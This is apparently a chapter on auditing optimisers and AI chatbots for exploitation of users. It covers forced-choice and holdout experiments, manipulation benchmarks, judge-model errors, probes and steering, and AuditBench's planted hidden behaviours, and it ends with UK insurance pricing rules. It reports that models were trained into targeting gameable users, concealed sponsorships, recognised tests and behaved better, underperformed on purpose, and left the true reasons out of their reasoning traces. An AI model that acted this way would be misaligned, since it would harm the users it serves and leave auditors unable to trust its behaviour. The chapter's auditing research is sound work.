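
The working test for exploitation compares what a company earns from a user with what it would earn if that user were attentive and free to act. A forced-choice experiment comes close to measuring the difference. At the renewal date, the company asks a random group of customers whether they want to stay, change plan or leave, and makes each answer equally easy to give. Everyone else renews automatically. Having to replace a payment card also prompts customers to choose, but an experiment can do this without making them enter new card details.

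Suppose each group has 1,000 customers. Under automatic renewal, 950 stay. In the forced-choice group, 700 choose to stay, 200 choose to leave and 100 don't answer. Automatic renewal therefore keeps about 150 people who would leave if asked. The 100 who didn't answer may be content, or may not know they are paying, so the full number lies between 150 and 250. To narrow the range, the company can pause service for those 100 and offer to restore it with one click. If 60 of them come back, the upper limit falls to 190.

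This shows how much inertia there is, but not whether an optimiser targets it. To find that out, the company has to check which customers account for the extra departures. If most are the highest-margin customers, or customers who never received a reminder, the optimiser is earning most from people who would leave if asked.

Prices should stay fixed during the experiment, because an optimiser with data on who was about to face a choice might quote those people lower prices. A follow-up experiment could provide that data and let prices change. If the optimiser then quotes £40 less to customers who have to renew actively, it had been charging them £40 extra for their expected inertia.

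Pausing the service isn't acceptable everywhere. A motor insurer, for example, has to continue the cover while it seeks an answer, because a driver who overlooks the question could end up uninsured. Asking the question on a page that lists everything the customer is about to lose would recreate the obstacles that the experiment should remove.

### Control groups and later regret

A company can measure the total effect of a long series of A/B tests by keeping a small random group, known as a *holdout*, on the original design for a year or more. In the earlier subscription example, six added steps reduced monthly cancellations from 2% to 1.06%. With about 2,700 subscribers in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a month.

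The company should later ask both groups whether they wanted the months they paid for, because the difference in retention doesn't show whether the steps persuaded people or wore them down. After a year, 88% of subscribers remain in the six-step group and 78.5% in the holdout, which has the original button. Suppose 10% of everyone who started in the six-step group say they paid for months they didn't want, compared with 3% in the holdout. The steps would then have led about seven more customers per hundred to pay for unwanted months, which would account for most of the extra retention. If the figure were 3% in both groups, the steps would look much more like persuasion. The survey has to include people who have already cancelled, because they may regret not having left sooner.

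People who ignore renewal notices probably ignore surveys too, so survey answers are likely to understate regret. Usage records can partly correct for this. A subscriber who hasn't opened the service for six months and doesn't reply to the survey is unlikely to be satisfied.

Asking chatbot users to rate answers a week later may be enough to expose ones like the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues observed. A company could keep a random group of users on the version of the model from before it was trained on ratings, and ask users of both versions a week later to rate how things turned out. If the trained version gets higher ratings than the earlier one at first but lower ratings a week later, it has probably learned to please users in ways that harm them.

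### Testing for what a company leaves out

A company can send only accurate messages and still leave out a useful one. To test for omission, an auditor has to list the messages the company could have sent. For a subscription service, these might include renewal reminders, suggestions of a cheaper plan and warnings that nobody has used the account for months. The auditor then calculates what share of eligible customers received each message.

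If 1,000 active and 1,000 dormant customers would all save money on a smaller plan, and the company told 400 of the active customers but only 50 of the dormant ones, it told fewer people in the group with more to gain. There may be an innocent reason, such as dormant customers having turned off marketing emails. The auditor can test that explanation by checking whether the same customers still received sales offers.

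A tester can give an AI assistant all the options and see which ones it plays down. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues. The assistant worked for a travel site with airline sponsors and could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the figure fell to 1%.

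The models could evidently make a fair comparison when asked. A tester can therefore ask the same question with and without requesting a table, and look for relevant facts that appear only in the table. In another version of the experiment, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline, but the open models still mentioned a sponsored alternative in 42% of trials. In 72% of those trials, they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

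Maier and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and had users describe money troubles. The open models promoted the lenders 96% of the time, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. These results aren't evidence that the models targeted people in financial trouble, because the experiment had no matching users with comfortable finances.

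An assistant can also bias a recommendation by leaving out questions beforehand. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shopping to study assistants that ask only about qualities in which the sponsored product excels. A shopper might care most about a phone's battery and a little about its camera. If the assistant asks only about the camera, a separate recommendation program with no information about the sponsorship may suggest the sponsored phone because it fits the shopper's answers. Anyone who tested only that program would find no bias. To detect it, the tester has to keep the products and the shopper's preferences fixed and change only the questions. The study includes cases in which the sponsored product is the best choice, so it doesn't treat every sponsored recommendation as harmful.

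### Manipulation benchmarks

Deliberately exposing vulnerable people to a harmful chatbot would be unethical, so most tests use written prompts or a language model that plays the user. Benchmarks collect these into a standard set. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, and found such behaviour in 48% of the answers. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) tested nearly 40 newer models with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and found average rates of about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. The two benchmarks use different prompts and categories, so the lower rates don't show that models improved. Attempts to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back were common in both, at rates of 77% in *DarkBench* and 72% to 75% in *DarkBench+*.

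DarkBench+ also tests whether a model steers users who admit that they know little about a subject towards a choice that benefits its developer or a third party. Models did this in about 18% of cases. This comes close to a test of targeted exploitation, but the benchmark reports no comparison with users who know the subject well. Adding the same question from an expert would make it a paired-profile test.

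More recent benchmarks use whole conversations. In *CogManip*, each simulated user has a profile that includes psychological weaknesses, and a judge model scores the assistant on 15 manipulative strategies, up to a total of 150 points. Of the 13 models, only DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini-3.1-pro and Kimi-K2.6 averaged more than 30. All four rank highly for general ability, but so does GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. Scores were higher in conversations about consumer choices than in those about emotional support.

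MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports on 48,540 simulated conversations with ten recent models. The models behaved desirably in 69% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53%. In emotional conversations, they refrained only 1.7% of the time from encouraging the user to keep talking or come back. Because almost every conversation fails this last measure, it does little to distinguish between models, and some of the definitions are still under review. MIT Media Lab also warns that the results describe behaviour in stress tests, not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

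An overall score can hide targeting, just as an average price can. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) is better suited to detecting targeting because it simulates both users with particular mental-health vulnerabilities and control users. The difference between the two groups' scores is more informative than either score alone.

### Simulated users and real people

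*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to change their views on a policy, an investment or a health supplement, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal of changing people's views. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy. Counting manipulative phrases, as many benchmarks do, is therefore a poor measure of harm.

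Manipulative cues were more common in simulated conversations than in real ones, so a benchmark may overstate what a model would do with real users. Tests on simulated customers can also overstate the effect on people's behaviour. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave people and AI shopping agents the same choices between products. Changes in price, ratings or sales messages shifted people's choices by up to about 10 percentage points, but shifted some agents' choices by more than 90 points.

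A language model told to play a dependent user may also write less clearly or sound more anxious, so the paired profiles differ in more than dependence. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the tester gives the simulated user one new trait and measures whether its answers to unrelated questions also change. For short exchanges, the tester can more simply write both users' messages in advance and change only the relevant line.

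### When the judge is a model

Because benchmarks produce thousands of conversations, another language model usually grades them, and small mistakes in setting up this judge can reverse the result. Two such mistakes by Maier and colleagues made the models look much safer. They at first limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, or fragments of words. The judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the share of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7% instead of about 65%. In another part of the experiment, the judge could see the assistant's private reasoning and treated the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. Concealment then appeared to occur in 3% of cases, whereas the original experiment had found about 96%.

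A judge may also favour its own developer. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the GPT and Claude judges did. For ImpactBench, human experts agreed with the judge in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. The judge reached the same verdict three times in a row on 82.5% of conversations.

That may be accurate enough to compare common behaviours, but not to find rare ones. In the earlier example of a model that harms 2% of users, if the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the number of random replies needed from each model rises from about 1,100 to 5,300. Ten well-chosen pairs would still have about a 75% chance of revealing the targeting, and a person could easily read all 20 replies.

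### Making the test resemble real use

Williams and colleagues compare their models' learned behaviour to a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but training on user ratings created this one, and the standard tests didn't contain the trigger.

A developer should start with real conversations of the kind used in training, including any stored notes about the user. The developer then changes one detail, such as whether the user is dependent, and runs both versions through the model as it was before and after training. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 2% to 80% for dependent users and stays at 1% for others. The gap has grown from 1 point to 79, so training has added 78 points of targeting. A test of the trained model alone would show the 79-point gap but not how much of it came from training.

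The test should also go through the product that people use. Researchers often send prompts directly to a model through a programming interface, which can bypass the chat app's memory and hidden instructions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, criticises most earlier work on the subject for this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two routes, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT.

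Even a realistic test can miss harmful behaviour if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model harms exploitable users 80% of the time, but recognises nine tests out of ten and then gives a safe answer. The tester would see harm in only 8% of attempts, and ten well-chosen pairs would have a 43% chance of showing none. A clean result would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is safe, although a harmful answer would still be a warning.

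Testers can check whether a model recognises tests by mixing test conversations with real ones and asking it which are which. If it does no better than chance, recognition is less likely to explain its good behaviour, although it might be hiding what it has noticed. If it can tell them apart, the tests need to be more realistic. ImpactBench adds typing errors to its simulated messages for this reason, but a real conversation with one detail changed should be harder to recognise as a test.

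## Interpretability tests

If an insurer removes tenure from its pricing model's inputs, a paired-profile test that varies only tenure will find no price difference. Long-standing customers may still pay more if the model can identify them some other way. An auditor who inspects the model's internals can learn which other signs of passivity it relies on, then vary those in the next behavioural test.

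### Tracing a price to its features

The simplest way to trace a quote is to change one input at a time and rerun the model, but inputs often interact, so the results can depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a model adds £80 only for customers who have both a long tenure and auto-renewal switched on. If the auditor starts with a new customer without auto-renewal and changes the tenure first, the quote stays the same, and auto-renewal then appears to add the whole £80. In the opposite order, tenure appears to add it. *Shapley values*, a widely used kind of feature-attribution score, average each feature's effect over all possible orders, so each feature gets £40.

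These scores can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose every long-tenure customer pays by direct debit and everyone else pays by card. One model adds £60 for long tenure, a second adds £60 for direct debit, and a third adds £30 for each. All three charge every real customer the same price. But when a long-tenure customer is compared with a recent customer who pays by card, tenure scores £60 in the first model, nothing in the second and £30 in the third. An auditor who checked only tenure's score would clear the second model. Some versions of the method allow for correlation, but they would split the credit evenly between tenure and direct debit in all three models, even though the first two models each use only one of these features.

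Changing features separately also creates customers who don't exist, such as someone with a ten-year tenure who made a first payment last week. The training data contains no such customers, so the model's price for one means little. It is safer to change tenure and its related features at the same time and score them as a group. In this example, the group scores £60 in every model.

### Checking whether other features replace tenure

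In another invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers, half of them long-standing. Each customer costs £200 to cover, and the insurer can quote £220 or £240. Recent customers bring in an average profit of £18 at the lower price but only £4 at the higher one, because most of them would leave. Long-standing customers bring in £19 at the lower price and £34 at the higher one, so the insurer charges them £240 and recent customers £220.

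The insurer then removes tenure from the model's inputs and retrains it. The inputs still include how customers pay and whether they have contacted the company in the past two years.

| Payment and contact | Customers | Of whom long-standing | Most profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct debit, no contact | 450 | 423 | £240 |
| Direct debit, some contact | 100 | 40 | £220 |
| Card, no contact | 100 | 25 | £220 |
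| Card, some contact | 350 | 12 | £220 |

Of the 500 long-standing customers, 423 still pay £240, and so do 27 recent ones. The average price gap between the two groups falls only from £20 to about £16, and the insurer's profit falls from £26 to £24.47 per customer.

To find out what a new model would use instead of tenure, an auditor should remove tenure, the auto-renewal setting and any prediction of renewal, which summarises the same information, and then retrain the model. Blanking out tenure in the old model only shows how much that model relied on it.

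Next, the auditor tries to predict tenure from the remaining features. Here, a rule that classes customers as long-standing if they pay by direct debit and never get in touch is right for 896 out of 1,000 customers. This suggests that the remaining features could act as proxies for tenure, but it doesn't prove that they do, because some legitimate risk factors also predict tenure. For example, older drivers have often been with their insurer longer, and age affects claims. The auditor therefore compares customers with the same expected claims. If those who look long-standing still pay more, other features are acting as proxies for tenure. The insurers that dropped variables correlated with vulnerability would have needed a similar check to know whether this had worked.

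Ranking models need an extra step. A feed scores each video by combining several predictions, such as expected viewing time and the chance of a like, so an auditor first finds out which of them raised the video's score. But the model may condense a viewer's history into a list of unlabelled numbers, so there is no feature called "rarely stops when a video ends" to delete. The auditor has to test whether the list contains that information and, if it does, remove it and see whether the ranking changes. Language models present the same problem on a larger scale.

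### Reading a language model's estimate of its user

Jiang and colleagues could often detect from a conversation alone that a reply exploited a customer's distress or money worries. But when the assistant had instructions to hide its sales goal, their detectors were only slightly better than chance at identifying whether a reply had such a goal behind it, unless they had been trained on similar examples. Someone with access to the model can look for causes that the conversation doesn't reveal.

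As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations* in each of its layers. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. The usual kind gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability = σ(θ · h),

where h is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

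Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a Llama 2 chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" and read the activations at the end of the phrase. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of conversations held out from training, depending on the attribute.

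Probes are less accurate on natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on requests that opened with a sentence revealing something about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar requests but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. The team used the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as labels, because they wanted to know what the model assumed about the user, which may be wrong.

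*Decoders* can answer open-ended questions about a model's activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained them on Llama 3.1 models. In real conversations, their decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. Its answers matched the gender implied by the model's later responses 73% of the time. The related *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains interpretability assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

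None of this work directly tests whether a user is easily led. Holmov and colleagues come closest, since the user attributes they study include trust in AI, emotional state, and whether the user is looking for the truth or for confirmation.

### A three-step test

To show that a model exploits users it takes to be easily led, an investigator has to establish that

1. the model represents the user as easily led;
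2. changing that representation changes the reply;
3. the change favours the reward over the user.

The first step alone proves little, because a model that protects dependent users also has to recognise them. A probe can also read plenty of information in the activations that never affects the reply. The model that Williams and colleagues started from may well have represented gullible users as gullible, yet it almost always gave them safe advice.

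For the second step, the investigator edits the activations while the words of the conversation stay the same. *Steering* adds a direction v, which stands for the attribute, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv.

To remove the attribute instead, the investigator subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Chen and colleagues steered ten layers of their chatbot and asked it 30 questions for each attribute. Another language model compared the answers given under opposite settings, such as high and low status, and matched them to the right setting 93% to 100% of the time. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights before steering, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low. The probes that read attributes most accurately were not the best for steering.

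Removing a trait from a model's activations is harder to do cleanly. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) had users hint at their race, gender or age before asking for five films, then compared each conversation with a neutral version. Recommendations tended to change more when the activations differed more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In one model, removing the direction for race cut the share of films associated with the user's race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. But those reductions required pushing the activations well past the point of exact removal. Across 18 tests on three models, the targeted kind of recommendation fell significantly in only seven, and the other attribute's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven. If removing the direction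 for "easily led" has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or the method may have failed to remove it.

Holmov and colleagues show why the second step needs controls. When they made a model treat people asking for harmful material as well-meaning, its refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size and changes to the user's apparent gender had much weaker effects, so the result seems to depend on perceived intent. However, the directions for "trusting" and "well-meaning" were almost the same, so an investigator who makes a user look more trusting also makes them look more well-meaning, and the model may answer more freely for that reason alone.

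The Hawaii answer passes the first two steps but not the third. It misinforms people whom the model takes to be poor, but nothing suggests that it earned the chatbot more reward, so it is evidence of bias rather than exploitation. For the user's side of the third step, Choi and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A gambler is unlikely to endorse encouragement that the model gave because it wins good ratings.

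To test whether a model gains reward by representing users as easily led, it is better to remove that representation for a gameable user than to add it for an independent one. In the invented ratings used earlier, the independent user rates honest advice 8 and encouragement 2, so adding the representation lowers the rating and doesn't seem to favour the reward. If removing it for the gameable user improves the advice while the rating falls from 9 to 5, the model was gaining reward at that user's expense.

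### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

Researchers can test auditing tools by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking investigators who don't know about it to find it. In an early test of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four human teams found that a model had a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and one by Taylor and colleagues, who found that chat access alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

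Human investigators can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

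| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model's reply has to continue, from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's activations. Tools that do, including sparse autoencoders and steering, helped on some models. Their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training, which used KTO, the same method as in the user-approval experiments.

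The investigator reliably found, just by chatting, models that flattered everyone or tried to form an emotional bond with the user. Behaviour aimed at particular people was much harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when prompts from a helper model made these models write messages as the user, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with the weaker training against confessing, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

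One likely reason for the failure is that several of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. If no prompt came from an Anthropic researcher, the relevant activity may never have appeared. Auditors therefore still need realistic inputs when they use internal tools, so a test for exploitation of dependent users needs conversations with such users.

These results may understate what the tools can do, because the investigator was a small model that often used them badly. But the tools may work less well on behaviours that emerge gradually, because the experimenters trained each behaviour in deliberately, which can leave clearer traces.

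### Sparse autoencoders and persona vectors

A probe can detect only the concepts an investigator has thought to test for. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label the features afterwards by reading the text that activates them, so in principle they could find a feature such as "user asks for reassurance" without looking for it.

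In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with a model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI governance. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. An investigator using an autoencoder still has to turn the features into a hypothesis and test it. On a model that cheated in programming tasks, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator failed to work out what they meant.

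*Persona vectors* are directions that correspond to traits of the assistant, such as sycophancy. Holmov and colleagues cite work that uses them to monitor and control such traits. A persona vector describes the assistant's behaviour, not the user, so a high average strength for the sycophancy vector would suggest general flattery. To detect targeting, an investigator would compare the vector's strength in replies to dependent and independent users who ask the same question.

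Steering along a trait can also produce false leads. Sheshadri's team steered the planted models towards honesty, and many then reported faults they didn't have. The investigator spent time on these false reports, which helps explain why honesty steering did worse than chat alone.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has the versions of a model from before and after an update can give them the same conversation and compare their activations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent do this, and it inferred what kind of data a model had trained on significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the activations, so the method may work less well after a broad update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o.

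Training on user ratings changes many things at once, including tone and length. To isolate targeting, the developer can compare how much the activations changed for two kinds of user:

D = [h_after(g) − h_before(g)] − [h_after(n) − h_before(n)].

Here g is a conversation with a gameable user's profile and n is the same conversation with another user's profile. If training made the model more cheerful with everyone, that change largely cancels out. Researchers can then test the remaining direction by steering.

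This version requires the developer to know which users are gameable. A developer who doesn't know could run one question through both models with thousands of real profiles, then sort the profiles by how much the activations differ between the two. If the profiles with the largest differences share a trait, such as a liking for red, that trait is a candidate for a paired-profile test. This approach is speculative because the largest differences may have nothing to do with harm.

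### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this trace may leave out the real reason a model treats someone differently. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks from 280 different users, whose names, email addresses and jobs appeared in the background information. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, the models reported slightly less confidence in their own behaviour and graded answers more harshly. On borderline requests, Claude treated Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than an average user. Yet only 118 of 14,066 reasoning traces (0.84%) mentioned recognising the user, though the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left some mentions out.

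Zhong and colleagues also compared 24 models from six families. Some older models mentioned the user's identity in as many as 64% of traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The shifts in behaviour were small and not obviously harmful, so the study is evidence about the limits of reasoning traces, not about exploitation.

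An investigator can check whether the written reasoning matters by switching it off. In this study, the change in confidence persisted without it for recognised researchers, so the reasoning wasn't the only cause. The effect shrank much more when the user instead said they worked in AI alignment, which suggests that the reasoning played a larger part in that case.

A trace that gives a user's dependence as a reason for encouraging them is a serious warning. Such traces appeared in the user-approval experiments. A trace with no such reason is only weak evidence in the model's favour, especially after training has taught the model to justify what earns reward. When Williams and colleagues confronted a trained model about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to "admit" that it tailored its answers. Such admissions also need checking, because the honesty-steered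 models in *AuditBench* show that they can be false.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have used these internal tools on models trained to exploit gameable users. Williams and colleagues based their main findings on the models' replies and written reasoning. They have released their code, and the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their main starting model, are public.

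The experiment would start with the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users. Researchers would train a probe on natural conversations to distinguish dependent from independent users, and test it on new ones. They would refit it at each stage of training, because training can move the information to a different place in the activations. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that new probes recovered high accuracy even after researchers trained a model against a probe, which offers some reassurance that refitting would work.

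The researchers would then remove the "dependent" direction from conversations with gameable users, add it to conversations with other users, and count the harmful replies. They would also need a separate control for each alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|
| The same edits to the original model | The effect was there before training |
| A model trained on sensible ratings from every user | Any training on ratings produces the effect |
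| A random direction of the same strength | Any disturbance makes replies worse |
| The user's apparent age or gender | Any change to the user's profile has this effect |
| The user's apparent intent | The model merely takes the user to be harmless |
| A model trained with independent users as the gameable ones | The model always treats dependent users this way, whoever rewards harm |

The comparison with the original model may be the most revealing. Williams and colleagues suspected that the word "gullible" at first made the model more careful. If so, making a user look dependent should lead to safer advice before training and more harmful advice afterwards, even though a probe might give the same reading both times.

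Suppose the trained model gives harmful replies to 80% of gameable users and 1% of others. If removing the direction cuts the first figure to 10%, the direction accounts for 70 of the 79 percentage points of targeting. With the ratings used earlier, the average score from gameable users would fall from 8.2 to 5.4. That would satisfy all three steps if the controls showed no similar effect and human experts, without knowing which version wrote each reply, agreed that the advice had improved. A hundred conversations in each condition would be enough to detect an effect this large.

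A second stage would test whether the tools can find targeting that the investigator doesn't expect. The researchers would train several models, each with a different sign of gameability, such as a favourite colour, a home town or a pet, and some models with no gameable users. Two groups of investigators would get the same user profiles and computing budget. One group would have only chat access, while the other would also get activations from before and after training. The researchers would then count how often each group found the right sign and how often it flagged a harmless model.

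Behavioural testing is hard to improve on here. In the earlier example, asking ten questions for each of 150 profiles would take 1,500 replies and would probably expose a group that made up 2% of users. To do better, the internal tools would have to find the sign with less work, or find it when the ten questions missed the subject on which the model exploits people.

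## Who could run the tests, and how early

A company can usually test its own optimiser long before anyone outside can. The table below compares three cases. The dates come from documents and news reports, but the last row is a hindsight reconstruction of the test that could have raised the first alarm.

| | UK home and motor insurance | Amazon Prime | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company held the data | 2014 at the latest | 2018 at the latest | Before launch on 24 April 2025 |
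| Outsiders could have seen the problem | At any renewal, one customer at a time; average figures by November 2017 | As soon as they tried to join or cancel | From launch |
| Complaint or leak | September 2018 | January 2021 and March 2022 | Within three days |
| Regulator acted | First papers in 2016, ban in January 2022 | Demand for information in 2021, lawsuit in 2023, settlement in September 2025 | Not before OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April |
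| Test that could have raised the first alarm | Pricing renewing customers as if they were new | Testing clearer wording, then checking who used Prime | Putting risky plans to the old and new models |

The insurance policy records that the FCA later collected for its market study begin in 2014, so insurers held the raw data by then, though perhaps not in a form they could easily use. In the sample that Chan and colleagues analysed, only 62% of home policies and half of motor policies from 2019 to 2021 included a figure for expected claims, which the margin-by-tenure test needs. Nearly all policies after the ban included one. Pricing a renewing customer as a new one needs only two quotes, so it avoids this problem.

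The FCA's evidence also took time to reach the public. Its October 2018 review used data collected from insurers in 2016, as Citizens Advice pointed out. Some figures were available earlier. *The insurance loyalty penalty*, which Citizens Advice published in November 2017, ten months before its super-complaint, cited an FCA finding that people who renewed over five years paid 70% more on average than new customers.

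According to the FTC, Amazon had a warning in 2018, when sign-ups fell in a test of clearer wording. Anyone could see the confusing pages, and in January 2021 the Norwegian Consumer Council filed a complaint about how hard it was to cancel. But outsiders couldn't see the sign-up figures, or how many members never used the service, until Business Insider reported on leaked documents in 2022 and the FTC sued.

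With GPT-4o the delay was only days, because many users noticed the flattery in ordinary conversations. If the update had harmed only the 2% of users who depended on the chatbot most, the problem might have gone undetected for much longer.

### What each party can see

| Who | What they can see | Tests they can run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | Quotes, experiment logs, usage and every version of the model | All of them | Lost revenue, and a written record of the result |
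| An outside auditor | Whatever the contract or court order covers | Any that the access allows, including retraining the model without certain inputs | Fees and staff time |
| A regulator | Records and documents from many companies | Margin by tenure, checks for omitted messages, and tests it orders companies to run | Years of work |
| Outsiders with test accounts | The prices, pages and answers their accounts receive | Paired profiles and counts of cancellation steps | Time, and many accounts |

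Some tests, such as running the same customer through its pricing software twice, cost a company almost nothing. Experiments on real customers cost more. In the earlier example of a £10 subscription, a reminder email cost the company about £30 per subscriber in expected payments, so testing it on 500 people would cost about £15,000. Most of that is money the company would have collected only because nobody reminded the subscribers.

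An auditor's usefulness depends on what access the company has to give. Amazon's settlement requires it to pay for an independent supervisor, but according to the FTC, the supervisor monitors only how the company distributes refunds. The supervisor doesn't have to check whether a new sign-up page enrols people by accident. To check that, an auditor would need the experiment log, the usage records and permission to run a holdout.

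The FCA spent almost £4 million on its insurance market study, mostly on staff, according to Insurance Age's *FCA spent nearly £4m on dual pricing market study*. That excludes what insurers spent supplying the data. The FCA's spending is still small compared with the £1.2 billion that customers paying high prices would have saved in 2018 alone if they had paid the average price for their risk.

Outsiders can compare first-year quotes in an afternoon, but a test account needs five years to receive its fifth renewal price. A consumer group could instead ask volunteers for their renewal notices and get each of them a new-customer quote on the same day, through the same sales channel. A company may replace a chatbot's model overnight, and outsiders can then compare the old and new models only if someone saved the old model's answers or can still use it.

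### Routine monitoring in UK insurance

The 2022 reforms turned a one-off investigation into routine monitoring. Insurers had to send the FCA data on how prices varied with customer tenure. By 31 March each year, a senior manager also had to attest that the firm had followed the pricing rules and did not discriminate against long-standing customers. FCA supervisors investigated when a firm couldn't attest, when its data looked suspicious, or when they heard of a possible breach, typically through a series of customer reports of higher renewal prices.

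The reliability of a firm's attestation depends on the checks behind it. In 2022 the FCA asked 48 brokers and 18 insurers how they had made sure they weren't discriminating by tenure. Only 11 of the 66 had records that met its expectations, according to Insurance Age's *Under 20% of firms meet FCA expectations on attestation records*.

The regulator has since removed several of these duties:

- The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) ended the annual attestation from 1 August 2025.
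- The FCA's *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) abolished three pricing returns from 1 April 2026 but left the main ones in place. Two of the three covered closed books, meaning products that insurers no longer sell to new customers.
- The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 142* (2026), published in June, removed the rule on keeping records for the attestations.

The FCA argued that there were "more proportionate ways" to hold senior managers accountable, in a statement quoted in Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*. Compliance has been expensive for some firms. Small firms that reported their costs to Chan and colleagues spent an average of £5.0 million each to adapt to the reforms (£2.2 million was forecast) and £0.8 million a year after that (£0.3 million was forecast). Large firms spent less than forecast at first (£6.3 million against £9.4 million)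 but more than forecast each year after that. Only nine home and six motor insurers responded, and those with high costs may have been more willing to. The figures cover the whole package of reforms, not just reporting.

The attestations were weak evidence because few firms kept adequate records, but they gave a named manager a reason to ask for a test every year. Losing the closed-book returns may matter more for detection. Closed books contain only existing customers, whose prices insurers often raised by the same amount every year before the ban.

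The ban itself remains. The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in February, promised a consultation on simplifying the pricing data further. The FCA's later consultation, *Simplifying the insurance rules*, closed on 19 September 2026 and listed no proposal to change the ban.

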